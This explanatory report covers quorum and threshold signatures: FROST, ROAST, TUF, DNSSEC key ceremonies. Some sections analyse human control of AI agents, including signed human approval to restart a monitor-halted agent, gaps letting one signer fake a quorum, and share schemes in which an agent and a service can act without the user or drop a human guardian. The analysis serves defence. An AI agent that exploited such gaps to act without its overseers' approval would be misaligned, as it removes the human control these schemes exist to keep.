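An honest signer never signs two different documents with the same version number, so everyone in the overlap must be dishonest if two conflicting documents are to exist. Let f be the number of dishonest signers. If the overlap always contains more than f people, at least one of them is honest and the conflict can't arise. The condition is

2k − n > f.

If a document needs signatures from three of five people, two quorums may share only one person, since 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. If that person is dishonest, they can sign two conflicting documents and give both enough signatures. If four signatures are required, any two quorums share at least three people, so one dishonest signer can't produce a conflict.

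| Quorum among five signers | Smallest possible overlap | Dishonest signers needed for a conflict | Absent signers who stop any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If any two of five signers can approve a document, even honest signers can create a conflict by accident, because two separate pairs may sign different documents without knowing about each other.

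The last column shows the drawback of a larger quorum. A dishonest signer can also refuse to sign, and when four of five must sign, one refusal causes a deadlock if another signer is unavailable. For the honest signers to reach a quorum on their own, k can be at most n − f. Combined with the overlap condition, this gives n > 3f. To meet both conditions with one dishonest signer, a firm therefore needs at least four signers, with a quorum of three. A quorum of four of five also meets both conditions.

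The formula counts only the signers on the old list. Signatures from the new list add no protection against a conflict, because the two versions of the new document may name different people, whose quorums need not overlap.

It also relies on honest signers never signing two different documents with the same version number, a rule they could easily break when correcting a mistake. Suppose four people have signed version 3 when the lawyer finds a mistake in it. They would naturally correct it and sign again, but a verifier on version 2 accepts only a document numbered 3, so the corrected document must also be numbered 3. There are then two valid documents numbered 3, even though nobody was dishonest. Unless the mistake is dangerous, the signers would do better to publish the flawed document and correct it in version 4.

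Publishing every root document in one place helps a three-of-five system considerably. If the founder and the finance director check the same public repository before they sign, as Sigstore's keyholders can, the purchasing manager can't easily show them different documents. If two conflicting version 3s already exist, the honest signers may be able to repair the split with a single version 4 that meets the quorum of each. If the two version 3s have too few honest signers in common, somebody has to visit the suppliers with a new first copy.

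### Approving one decision: the Accountability Proof Block

TUF's signers approve a list of keys. A quorum can also approve a single decision about an agent, and *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a record for this, the Accountability Proof Block. It applies when monitoring software has halted an agent because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline for too long. The agent may not restart itself. A registered person must decide whether to let it resume, bar the action, or change the baseline.

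The block has three parts. The system writes the evidence, E, which consists of six items: a digest of the approved baseline, the measured drift, the time, a random event number, a digest of the agent's activity so far and the cause of the halt. The human supplies the decision, D, with a name, the choice made, the reason and the scope. The signature then covers both parts:

σ = Sign(private key, E followed by D).

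The system can't forge the person's approval because it doesn't have the private key, and the person can't alter the evidence afterwards without invalidating the signature. This ties the approval much more closely to what was happening when the person gave it than the founder's grant to agent A did. The signature doesn't prove that the evidence was true, since a compromised monitoring system could write false evidence and an honest signer might approve it.

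In the k-of-n version, at least k different registered people sign the same evidence and decision. The number k is sent with the block, but the signatures don't cover it, so anyone who handles the block could change a requirement for two signatures to one. To prevent this, the verifier has to take k from its own settings. In TUF, the signed document includes the quorum. The k-of-n definition also omits the recency check for ordinary blocks, which had a limit of 300 seconds in the tests. Gathering a quorum may well take more than five minutes, but without some other limit, someone could use a weeks-old approval to restart an agent after circumstances had changed.

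Fernandez tested the k-of-n version in what the paper calls Experiment E, with three registered signers named Alice, Bob and Carol. There were seven scenarios, each with 1,000 events:

| Signatures submitted | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | accepted |
| Alice | 2 | rejected, too few |
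| Alice and Bob | 3 | rejected, too few |
| Alice and a forged signature for Bob | 2 | rejected, invalid signature |
| Alice, counted twice | 2 | rejected, duplicate signer |

The last two rows test signature checking with 2,000 attempts to get past a two-signature rule using one stolen key. The verifier accepted none of them, which shows that it counts signers correctly and rejects forged signatures. The counting check matters because a verifier that counted Alice twice would make the quorum useless. The 1,000 attempts to forge Bob's signature add little, because the signature scheme already makes forgery infeasible without his key.

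The experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to compromise people, for example by bribing Bob, stealing his key or misleading him about what he is signing. If an attacker obtained both keys, the verifier would accept the result, as it should. Fernandez places compromised signers outside the basic protocol's threat model and offers multiple signatures as one remedy. The paper's main simulation didn't involve human decisions either. A software rule decided for Alice, and with the default settings it let the agent resume all 1,800 times.

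The procedure for changing the quorum's members has a gap. Fernandez keeps the register of signers read-only for the agent's software and treats any change to it as a change of baseline, which needs its own signed block. However, the paper suggests requiring k signatures on that block only as an option that operators can turn on. If an operator requires two signatures to restart an agent but only one to change the register, Alice can add a second key under an invented name and then provide both signatures herself. TUF closes this gap by default, because the quorum that must sign changes to the root document must also sign changes to its own membership.

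One of the paper's fault tests nearly covers the same weakness. Fernandez registered a wrong public key for Alice, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 blocks she had properly signed. But an attacker would replace her key in the register with his own and sign with the matching private key. The verifier would then accept his signature as hers.

### Joint approval in HDP

The HDP token, which records a human's authorisation for a chain of agents, offers a simpler form of joint approval. In Dalugoda's March 2026 design, the approvers act in sequence. The founder issues token T1, and the finance director then issues token T2, which includes T1's identifier as its parent. A verifier checks each token separately and confirms that the two are linked and belong to the same working session.

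This needs no new cryptography, and an auditor can see who approved what. But the finance director can't issue T2 until the founder has issued T1, and a third approver would have to wait for both. Tokens last 24 hours by default, so T1 may expire while the others are still travelling.

T1 is also valid without T2, and it has no field to show that a second approval is necessary, so the verifier has to get that requirement from somewhere else. The parent link is ambiguous too, because HDP uses the same link when a new token replaces an old one. The link from T2 to T1 therefore doesn't show whether the finance director is adding his approval to the founder's or whether T2 replaces T1. The link contains T1's identifier but not a digest of its contents, so a careful verifier should also compare the scopes of the two tokens. If one company service signs tokens for both people with the same key,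 anyone who steals that key can produce both tokens.

Dalugoda planned to add simultaneous approval in version 0.2, so that any M of N people could authorise a task without waiting for one another. Any three of the manufacturer's five signers could then approve an order, in any sequence. The plan relies on threshold signatures, in which the holders of key shares jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature. An auditor now reads a separate token from each approver, but with a joint signature might no longer be able to tell which three had signed.

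## Threshold signatures: one signing key that no one holds

A threshold signature builds the quorum into the key. Each of the manufacturer's signers holds a key share, and a quorum of them together produce one signature. The supplier's verifier checks it against one public key, just as if the founder had signed alone. No signer ever has the whole private key, so a thief gains little by stealing one signer's share. However, the signature doesn't show the verifier who took part, or even that there was a quorum.

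### Splitting a secret number

The usual way to split a key is a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, a dealer can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks a slope of 3 at random, so f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The founder gets f(1) = 10. The purchasing manager gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2, and the finance director gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

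The founder and the finance director can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which people take part. For positions 1 and 3 they are

founder: 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2 = 7

finance director: 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2 = 5.

Modulo 11, 3/2 is 7 because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3. The weighted sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7. If the purchasing manager replaced the finance director, the weights would be 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 also leaves 7.

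One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The founder's share of 10 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all eleven possible secrets. For a three-of-five quorum, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n quorum needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use a modulus of about 76 digits, which leaves too many possible secrets to guess.

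### Signing without rebuilding the key

If holders combine two shares to compute 7, sign the order and then delete the 7, the computer that combines the shares briefly has the whole key. An attacker who controls it at that moment can copy the key and sign alone from then on, and whoever administers the computer is a single human root. Shares used this way protect a key in storage, such as a backup divided between two safes, but not a key in use. A dealer who creates the key before splitting it poses the same danger, which the holders can avoid by generating their shares jointly.

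Schnorr signatures make it possible to sign with the shares still apart. An ordinary signer with private key s produces one as follows:

1. She picks a random number r, the nonce, for this signature only, and computes a public commitment R from it.
2. She hashes R, her public key and the message to get a number c, the challenge.
3. She computes z = r + c × s and publishes R and z as the signature.

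The nonce hides the key. Anyone who learned r could subtract it from z, divide by c and obtain s.

The formula only adds secrets together and multiplies them by public numbers, so each holder can compute a part of it. The founder's weighted share is 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves 4, and the finance director's is 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves 3. Together they make the key, 7, but neither person has to disclose anything. Suppose the founder's nonce is 4, the finance director's is 2, and the challenge is 5. Their partial signatures are

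founder: 4 + 5 × 4 = 24, which leaves 2

finance director: 2 + 5 × 3 = 17, which leaves 6.

The sum is 8. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 4 + 2 = 6 would have computed 6 + 5 × 7 = 41, which also leaves 8.

The verifier's check also works with small numbers if public keys and commitments are powers of 2 modulo 23. The public key is then 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. The founder publishes the commitment 2⁴ = 16 and the finance director publishes 2² = 4. Their product, 64, leaves 18, which is the commitment to the combined nonce of 6 that neither of them knows. The verifier checks that 2⁸ equals 18 × 13⁵, and both sides leave 3. The verifier needs the public key and the signature, but no information about shares. Anyone can work back from the public key, 13, to the signing key, 7, when the numbers are this small, but not when they are full size.

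### FROST

This toy version assumes that everyone behaves. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a protocol that stays secure when some signers cheat. The document, RFC 9591, comes from the internet's research task force and is not a formal standard. A coordinator, which can be a server or one of the signers, carries messages between the participants in two rounds:

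1. Each signer creates two secret nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each. The message plays no part yet, so signers can do this in advance.
2. The coordinator sends the message and the full list of commitments to every participating signer. Each signer checks that her own commitments are on the list, then hashes the group's public key, the message, the list and her own number to get a binding factor, ρ. Her partial signature is z = d + ρe + c × weight × share. She sends it back and deletes both nonces.

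The coordinator never holds a secret. It adds the partial signatures and should check the total before releasing it. An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 signers can't forge a signature but can prevent the group from signing.

The binding factor defeats a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. Suppose the signers use one nonce each, as in the toy version, and the finance director is dishonest. He has the founder approve two small orders at the same time. Her nonces are 4 and 9, the challenges are 5 and 3, and her weighted share is 4, so her partial signatures are 2 and 10. They add up to 12, which leaves 1 when divided by 11. She would have given the same partial signature for a nonce of 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 2, and a challenge of 5 + 3 = 8, since 2 + 8 × 4 = 34 also leaves 1. If the finance director can find a large order whose challenge is 8, he can complete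 a signature on it without her approval.

Each challenge comes from a hash, so he can't choose it directly. But once he has seen the founder's commitments, he can try different commitments of his own across many open sessions until the challenges add up to the total he needs. In FROST, however, each new attempt changes the list of commitments, which changes ρ and therefore the founder's nonce, d + ρe. The total he needs then changes with every attempt.

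A signer who uses the same nonce with two different challenges exposes her key share. If the founder used the nonce 4 with challenges 5 and 6, her partial signatures would be 2 and 6. Their difference is 4, her weighted share, and dividing by her public weight of 7 gives 10, her actual share. FROST therefore derives each nonce from 32 fresh random bytes as well as the key share, and forbids signers to reuse one. An agent that holds its share on a virtual machine may still reuse a nonce if its operator restores the machine from a snapshot taken between the two rounds.

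### When a signer drops out

FROST fixes the list of signers before anyone signs, so one participant can spoil an attempt by sending a wrong number or not answering. The coordinator can identify a wrong number by checking each partial signature against that signer's share of the public key. Suppose the finance director sends 7 instead of 6. The coordinator computes 2⁷, which leaves 13, but the result should be 18 given his commitment and public share, so it knows to exclude him. A silent signer is harder to handle, because she may be hostile, offline or slow. Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect silence and decide how to respond.

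Retrying with random groups of signers could take a while. If three of five signers must sign and two are uncooperative, only one of the ten possible trios will succeed. *ROAST* (Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues, 2022) proposes a wrapper around FROST that guarantees a signature as long as enough honest signers eventually answer. Arch Network's *Understanding ROAST* describes the coordinator as running several signing sessions at once with different groups of signers.

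To keep the number of sessions small, the coordinator invites a signer to a new session only after she has answered the previous one correctly. Each failed session therefore includes at least one uncooperative signer who is never invited again. With two such signers among five, at most two sessions can fail before one succeeds. The coordinator never has to decide how long to wait before calling someone absent. FROST meets the three requirements of *ROAST* because it has only one round of actual signing, identifies signers who send bad values, and stays secure when sessions overlap.

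ROAST can't produce a signature if fewer than k signers are willing, so it doesn't resolve deadlocks. It also suits machines better than people. If people approve by touching a hardware key, their devices would have to remember the approval, or they would have to approve the same order again in each new session.

### The harder case of ECDSA

Many existing systems, including ordinary Ethereum accounts, don't accept Schnorr signatures. They use ECDSA, whose formula divides by the nonce and so multiplies two secrets together. Multiplying secrets that are split into shares is harder than adding them. For example, one secret might be 4 + 3 and the other 2 + 5, where the founder holds 4 and 2 and the finance director holds 3 and 5. The product of the secrets is 7 × 7 = 49. The founder can compute 4 × 2 = 8 and the finance director can compute 3 × 5 = 15, but the remaining 26 is 4 × 5 + 3 × 2,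 and each of those products needs a number from both people.

Threshold ECDSA protocols compute these mixed terms with other methods, such as encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and add proofs that each participant followed the rules. This added complexity leaves more room for error. Implementations have had flaws that exposed keys, in some cases because the software omitted a check, which let a dishonest participant extract the other shares. In the talk *ROAST*, Ruffing gives simpler multi-party signing as the main reason to prefer Schnorr signatures to ECDSA in Bitcoin, ahead of speed and a firmer security proof. A firm choosing a new signature format for its agents can use Schnorr, but one whose agents must use existing Ethereum accounts usually can't.

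### Standards and quantum computers

NIST has not yet standardised a threshold signature scheme. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites teams to submit specifications, open-source code and performance measurements, and requires a proof of security against participants who actively cheat. The call aims to create a public collection of reference material that NIST could use to develop later recommendations. Schemes for NIST's own signature algorithms must produce signatures that ordinary verifiers accept.

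Teams have to present a plan before they submit anything. NIST lists 60 plans in three rounds: 26 for a workshop in January 2026, ten for talks in July, and 24 for talks scheduled between 30 September and 13 October. The plans include FROST and several other Schnorr and ECDSA schemes, as well as proposals for encryption and supporting tools. The call set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete packages, but NIST later postponed confirming a deadline until after the third round of talks. This may also delay the first NIST assessment, which Brandão and Peralta expected in about 2027. NIST's separate notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

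FROST also has a limited life, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could compute the private key from a Schnorr or ECDSA public key. Splitting the private key doesn't prevent this, since the attacker needs only the public key. NIST plans to disallow these signatures on their own by 2035, though it may permit them alongside a quantum-resistant one. The limited life matters more for a trust root than for a single order, because a key built into a supplier's equipment may have to last for decades.

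ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant signature algorithm that NIST has standardised, has at least three proposed threshold versions: Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. ML-DSA is hard to split among several holders because its security depends on keeping certain secret numbers small, while Shamir's weights can turn small numbers into large ones. A signer must also discard any attempt whose result would leak information about the key, and the holders must make that decision together without revealing the attempt. Other threshold schemes start from different algorithms. Hermine, which PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists beside Mithril, has its own signature format, so a supplier would have to install a new verifier to use it.

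A firm that wants a quantum-resistant quorum sooner can use multisignatures instead. It can list five ordinary ML-DSA public keys in its root document and require signatures from any three, since counting signatures works with any signature algorithm.

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) offers another way to separate the quorum from the algorithm, designed for digital asset custody systems. The members jointly compute a "seal", a number that depends on secrets fixed at setup and on the operation they are approving, and the custody system releases the asset if the seal is correct. A group smaller than the threshold learns nothing about the secrets. But a seal isn't a signature. It works only in a system built to check it, so the manufacturer couldn't send one to a supplier that expects a signed grant.

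### One signature or several

The choice between a multisignature and a threshold signature affects the verifier, the signers and anyone who later investigates. Ed25519, a widely used form of Schnorr signature that FROST can produce, gives a concrete comparison for three signers out of five:

| | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature data | 192 bytes, plus labels for the signers | 64 bytes |
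| Public keys the verifier stores | 5 | 1 |
| What the verifier must do | check each signature and count distinct signers | check one ordinary signature |
| What outsiders can see | who signed and how many had to | neither |
| If a signer drops out | any other signer's signature will do | the group starts another session |

The 128-byte saving is trivial for a bearings order but matters on a blockchain, where users pay for the data and computation in each transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares threshold signing with wallets in which a program on the blockchain counts the signatures. Users pay extra for the counting, and these wallets work only where the blockchain supports such programs. A payment with a threshold signature costs the same as one signed by a single person and works wherever the blockchain accepts the underlying signature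 algorithm.

Compatibility is the strongest reason to split a key. If the supplier's old verifier accepts only one public key and can't check for a quorum, the manufacturer can still split the matching private key among five people without the supplier changing anything.

Privacy is another benefit. In *ROAST*, a post on the blog of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, Ruffing, Jin and Nick say they want payments from shared wallets to look like any others, which makes it harder to analyse the records and track people. The manufacturer's signers might welcome the same protection, since a thief who doesn't know their names can't tell whom to rob or threaten.

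But the supplier loses evidence it might want about who controls the key. The founder could claim that three of five colleagues control it when the whole key is on her laptop, and the signatures would look the same. She could also lower the quorum later without anyone outside noticing. Algithami considers it an advantage that firms can change many such policies without a blockchain transaction, but a trading partner that relied on the old policy may disagree. With a multisignature, the supplier sets or approves the quorum and checks it every time.

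Multisignatures also make failures easier to diagnose. In the Accountability Proof Block, the signed record that lets people restart a halted agent, Fernandez has the verifier return different errors for too few signatures and for an invalid one, so an operator can tell a missing signer from a possible attack. If threshold signing fails, the verifier receives either no signature or an invalid one, and only the coordinator may know why.

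People who sign a few times a year are usually better off with separate signatures, which they can add on different days and in any order. Threshold signing suits machines that are always online. The five root keys in the manufacturer's root document can therefore stay separate, but the purchasing department's key, which has to be available every day, is a good candidate for splitting. If the department divides it among three servers and requires two to sign, a thief who breaks into one server can't admit fake agents.

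### Finding out who signed

A plain threshold signature doesn't identify its signers. If the founder had signed the order with the purchasing manager instead of the finance director, the signature would have verified against the same public key, and an auditor couldn't have told the difference. This matters for HDP because Dalugoda also plans for later versions to show which agent produced each entry in the chain, and mentions threshold or multisignature schemes as ways to do it. Separate keys for each agent would work, but a plain threshold signature would hide which agents signed.

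The coordinator could keep the partial signatures as a record of who signed, since each one matches a particular signer's public share. This works if one signer is dishonest but fails if a whole quorum is. The founder and the finance director can pool their shares, 10 and 5, recover the line 7 + 3x, and calculate that the purchasing manager's share is 2. They can then create a partial signature in his name, making it look as though he approved an order he never saw.

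For a better record, each signer first signs the order with a personal key unrelated to her share. The firm stores these signatures in a log, and the group then produces the threshold signature for the supplier. The supplier receives one compact signature, while the auditor can see from the log who signed. A dishonest quorum could still leave the log empty, but it couldn't add an innocent colleague's signature. If every signer's device withholds its partial signature until the log contains all the personal signatures, one honest participant is enough to prevent an unlogged order.

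Accountable threshold schemes produce signatures that show anyone who signed. One approach attaches a short list of the signers, which takes only five bits for a group of five. The verifier combines the public keys of the people on the list and checks one joint signature against the result, so a false list makes the check fail. The data stays small, but the verifier needs new software.

Firms that want both privacy and accountability can use schemes that encrypt the list of signers. The signers attach a proof that the encrypted list is correct, and only an auditor with a tracing key can decrypt the list. The tracing key also needs protection, because a thief who copies it can learn who signed each message.

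An ordinary verifier is enough for a small group. Protocols such as MuSig let all the members of a fixed group sign under one combined public key. Five people can form ten different trios, so the manufacturer could give the supplier ten public keys, one for each trio. Every signature would look ordinary, and the key that verified it would show which three people had signed. The method doesn't scale, since eleven signers out of twenty would require 167,960 keys.

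### Which pairs can act without a human

Some designs give a share to the agent itself. OpenAgents' *Sovereign Identity* describes a plan in which an agent has its own identity on Nostr, an open messaging network where participants are known by their public keys. The private key exists only as three shares, and any two can sign:

- The agent's software holds one, for example in a secure chip on the operator's device.
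- A marketplace holds one and checks its rules before signing, such as whether the agent has a licence for the skill it is offering.
- A guardian holds one for recovery, in case either of the others loses its share.

The OpenAgents plan is meant to protect an agent's identity from the person who operates the agent, whereas most multi-party roots protect a firm from a careless or dishonest key holder. According to OpenAgents, an operator who could extract the key could impersonate the agent to marketplaces, payment services and other agents. The plan uses FROST, with a protocol called Bifrost to carry messages between the share holders. OpenAgents describes it as "planned and specified", so there is no experience of how it works in use.

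Any two-of-three scheme has three pairs, and they have very different powers here:

| Pair | Is a human involved? | What the pair can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and marketplace | No | The agent's everyday work, within the marketplace's rules |
| Agent and guardian | Only if the guardian is a person | Act without the marketplace's check |
| Marketplace and guardian | Only if the guardian is a person | Sign in the agent's name without the agent |

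The agent and the marketplace can do everything without a human, as the design intends. If the guardian is an automated backup service, so can every other pair. OpenAgents is right that no single party can impersonate the agent, but the marketplace and the guardian can do it together. The operator has no share, so he has no veto. He can stop the agent from signing by switching off his device, but the other two can keep signing in its name.

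OpenAgents also lets an agent replace its signers by publishing a new configuration. If the two-of-three rule applies to that change too, the agent and the marketplace could remove a human guardian without the guardian's consent.

The designs in Algithami's survey are meant to keep people in control. Possible share holders are the user's phone or hardware wallet, the computer that runs the agent, a policy service that enforces spending limits, and a secure signing module. An attacker who takes over the agent gets only one share, which gives the user time to replace it. Algithami adds that these designs can require the user's approval for payments the agent proposes and let a policy service veto a payment by refusing to sign.

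Algithami also suggests requiring two of three shares instead of all three, to reduce the risk that one absent party blocks everything. But if the agent, the user and the policy service hold one share each, neither the user nor the policy service has a veto, because the agent can pay with the help of either one. If a manipulated agent proposes a payment within the spending limits, it can go through without the user's approval. Algithami recognises part of the problem, warning that a policy service is only advisory if its signature is optional, but stops all payments when it fails if its signature is compulsory.

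A party holding w of the n shares has a veto only when the other n − w shares are fewer than the k needed to sign. When everyone holds one share, this requires k = n, so a scheme that can still sign after losing any one shareholder gives nobody a veto.

Unequal shares can give the human a veto without making everyone else indispensable. Suppose there are four shares and three must sign. The user's phone holds two, while the agent and the policy service hold one each:

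| Who signs | Shares | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 2 | No |
| Agent and policy service | 2 | No |
| User and agent | 3 | Yes |
| User and policy service | 3 | Yes |

No payment can go out without the user, and the user can still pay if the agent or the policy service fails. But if the phone breaks, the remaining two shares can't sign anything, so the user needs a way to recover. The agent also has to wait for the user before each payment, which rules out trading at machine speed.

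A compromise would be to make the threshold depend on the amount, so that the agent and the policy service could approve small payments by themselves but larger ones would need the user. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* lists such rules, along with unequal shares, as possible extensions of its design, but its security analysis covers only the basic version. With ordinary threshold signatures, the manufacturer could use one public key that machines control, with a grant limited to €4,000 per order, and another that requires a human share. The supplier's verifier has to enforce the limit, because the machines holding shares of the first key could also use it to sign a larger order.

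Some of the surveyed designs deliberately remove the human from signing. For strategies that need fast trading, Algithami describes agents that sign through a threshold service or a secure chip after automatic checks. A chip that holds the whole key is a single point of failure, even if software can't read the key. In another design, agents replace the human quorum. Some propose a transaction, others test it in simulation and vote, and a simple executor carries out whatever passes. Algithami names collusion between the agents as the main danger and suggests choosing diverse agents with independent operators and requiring deposits that are forfeited for misbehavior. No human approves individual transactions in this design, so the last human decision is the choice of voting agents and quorum.

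## Creating, replacing and recovering keys

The manufacturer's five signers won't all stay with the firm, and one will eventually lose a key. A shared root therefore needs ways to create keys, replace them and recover from their loss. The longest public record of this work comes from the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into computers' numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to these translations that lead back to a single key pair, the root zone's key signing key (KSK). Resolvers, the computers that look up names for internet users, store the pair's public key as a trust root. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, has managed the KSK since 2010 through its IANA department.

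### Splitting a key with or without a dealer

Multisignature keys are simple to create because each signer makes a key pair and nobody else handles the private key. A threshold key is one key in several pieces, so somebody has to produce the pieces.

The easiest way to create a key held in shares is to appoint a dealer, who generates the key, splits it, hands out the shares and deletes the original. The shares' holders can't check that the dealer deleted it, and a dealer who keeps a copy remains a single human trust root.

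Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Every holder deals out a secret of his or her own, and the key is the sum of those secrets, which nobody ever adds up. In the earlier two-of-three example, with arithmetic modulo 11, each holder would draw a random line. Suppose the founder draws 2 + 4x, the purchasing manager 6 + x and the finance director 10 + 9x. Each of them privately sends the others the value of the line at their positions, and everyone adds up the numbers received, including their own:

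| Line drawn by | Founder (position 1) | Purchasing manager (position 2) | Finance director (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Purchasing manager | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Finance director | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum, modulo 11 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The sums equal the shares the dealer handed out earlier from the line 7 + 3x, but this time nobody chose that line or has seen the 7.

The public key is also the same as in the earlier example. The founder publishes 2² = 4, the purchasing manager publishes 2⁶, which is 18 modulo 23, and the finance director publishes 2¹⁰, which is 12 modulo 23. Multiplying 4, 18 and 12 modulo 23 gives the public key, 13.

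A dishonest holder might send numbers that don't lie on one line, so each holder also publishes 2 raised to the power of their line's slope. The founder publishes 2⁴ = 16. The purchasing manager can then check the 10 she sent him by confirming that 2¹⁰ and 4 × 16² leave the same remainder, 12. Each holder must also prove that they know the secret behind the published value. Otherwise the last to publish could choose a value that cancels out the others'.

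If fewer than k holders collude, none of them learns the key. But the holders have to coordinate. Five holders must exchange 20 private messages, and one who sends bad numbers or drops out can force the rest to start again.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires DNSSEC's operators to keep the KSK whole inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. A module signs only after three of seven authorised people have inserted their smartcards. Acting as the dealer, the module splits only the key that encrypts the KSK's backups, into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The operators avoid a human dealer but have to trust the module's manufacturer and everyone who handles the module.

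### Custodians, ceremonies and a jammed safe

To make that trust easier, IANA holds witnessed key ceremonies at two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, who are volunteers from the technical community. They cannot be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, which signs the root zone's everyday data. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, an officer typically attends one or two ceremonies a year, helps to activate the device and attests that the ceremony was carried out properly.

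*Signing the root in public* (2025), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, is one officer's account of the work. He checks seals, serial numbers and tamper-evident bags, and carries a metal key that opens one of the inner boxes. Other people can open the safes around the boxes. The smartcards stay in the facility, and the published policy gives them all the same PIN, 11223344, so security depends on locks and witnesses rather than memorised secrets.

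On 11 February 2020, a day before the fortieth root KSK ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found a fault that kept them out of one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020), the head of IANA, postponed the ceremony and named the replica site in Virginia as a possible alternative. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the contents of the safe were not at risk. Repair work began that Friday, and the safe was open by Saturday evening UTC. In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, Davies (2020) then rescheduled the ceremony for about three days after its original start. No signer had lost a key or refused to sign, but even a complete quorum can't act if all its members depend on a safe that won't open.

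Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them at the ceremony of 23 April. The Register (2020) adds that ICANN had considered drilling open three boxes instead. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures rather than the usual three, because nobody knew when people could travel again.

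This kept the system running but weakened the quorum. Three cards can activate the KSK, so ICANN's staff held enough deposit-box keys to use it with no outside officer present. IANA had also revised its policy on 7 April to let staff prepare signatures further in advance. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, and the operator must store the later ones securely until they are nearly due.

### Changing the public key

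In a multisignature system, replacing a signer means publishing a new root document under the update rule described earlier, which verifiers download when they next check for updates. Replacing a single public key that millions of machines have stored, such as DNSSEC's root key, is harder. ICANN generates a new key, publishes it alongside the old one, starts signing with it and finally revokes the old one.

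DNS resolvers can adopt a new key automatically under a standard called RFC 5011. If the new key appears in a list signed with the old key and stays there for 30 days, the resolver adds it to its store of trusted keys. The wait gives the key's owner time to notice if a thief uses the old key to introduce another. Resolvers with manually configured trust roots or software that is too old may miss the change and then fail to look up names.

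ICANN planned its first change of the DNS root key for 11 October 2017. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) says that confusing signals from resolvers led it to postpone for a year. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a CircleID article by authors from Verisign and ICANN, says they used the time to contact developers whose software lacked the new key and operators whose resolvers apparently weren't using it. ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018, and four days later its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. This is ICANN's own assessment, though it also found no sign of problems widespread enough to justify going back to the old key. ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) records that it revoked the old key in 2019.

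The next change came eight years later. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives a key's intended life as about five years, and the paper from Verisign and ICANN mentions an original plan for a three-year cycle. The pandemic disrupted the work. ICANN then generated a replacement in 2023 but retired it because the hardware holding it was no longer supported. The key that took over dates from 2024. ICANN published it on IANA's website that July and added it to the root zone in January 2025. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their stored keys had adopted it.

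ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports of effects on some systems and was still assessing them. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Even this change kept the same signature algorithm. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) discusses moving from RSA, in use since 2010, to ECDSA. Keys of both kinds would be in place for about two years during the move. A large quantum computer could break either algorithm, so the root would eventually need another change.

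### Reissuing shares under the same public key

When a holder of a threshold key leaves, the remaining holders can issue new shares of the same key, so verifiers don't have to change anything.

Suppose the purchasing manager leaves and the lawyer takes his position in the two-of-three group. The founder and the finance director have the weighted shares 4 and 3, which add up to the key, 7. Each splits their weighted share using a new random line, without revealing the share to the other. The founder picks 4 + 8x and the finance director picks 3 + 9x. The lines add up to 7 + 17x, which becomes 7 + 6x after subtracting 11 from 17. At position 2, the lawyer receives 9 from the founder and 10 from the finance director, which add up to 19, or 8 after subtracting 11. The founder's new share is 2 and the finance director's is 3. Any two of the three new shares still give 7, and nobody had to rebuild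 the key to create them.

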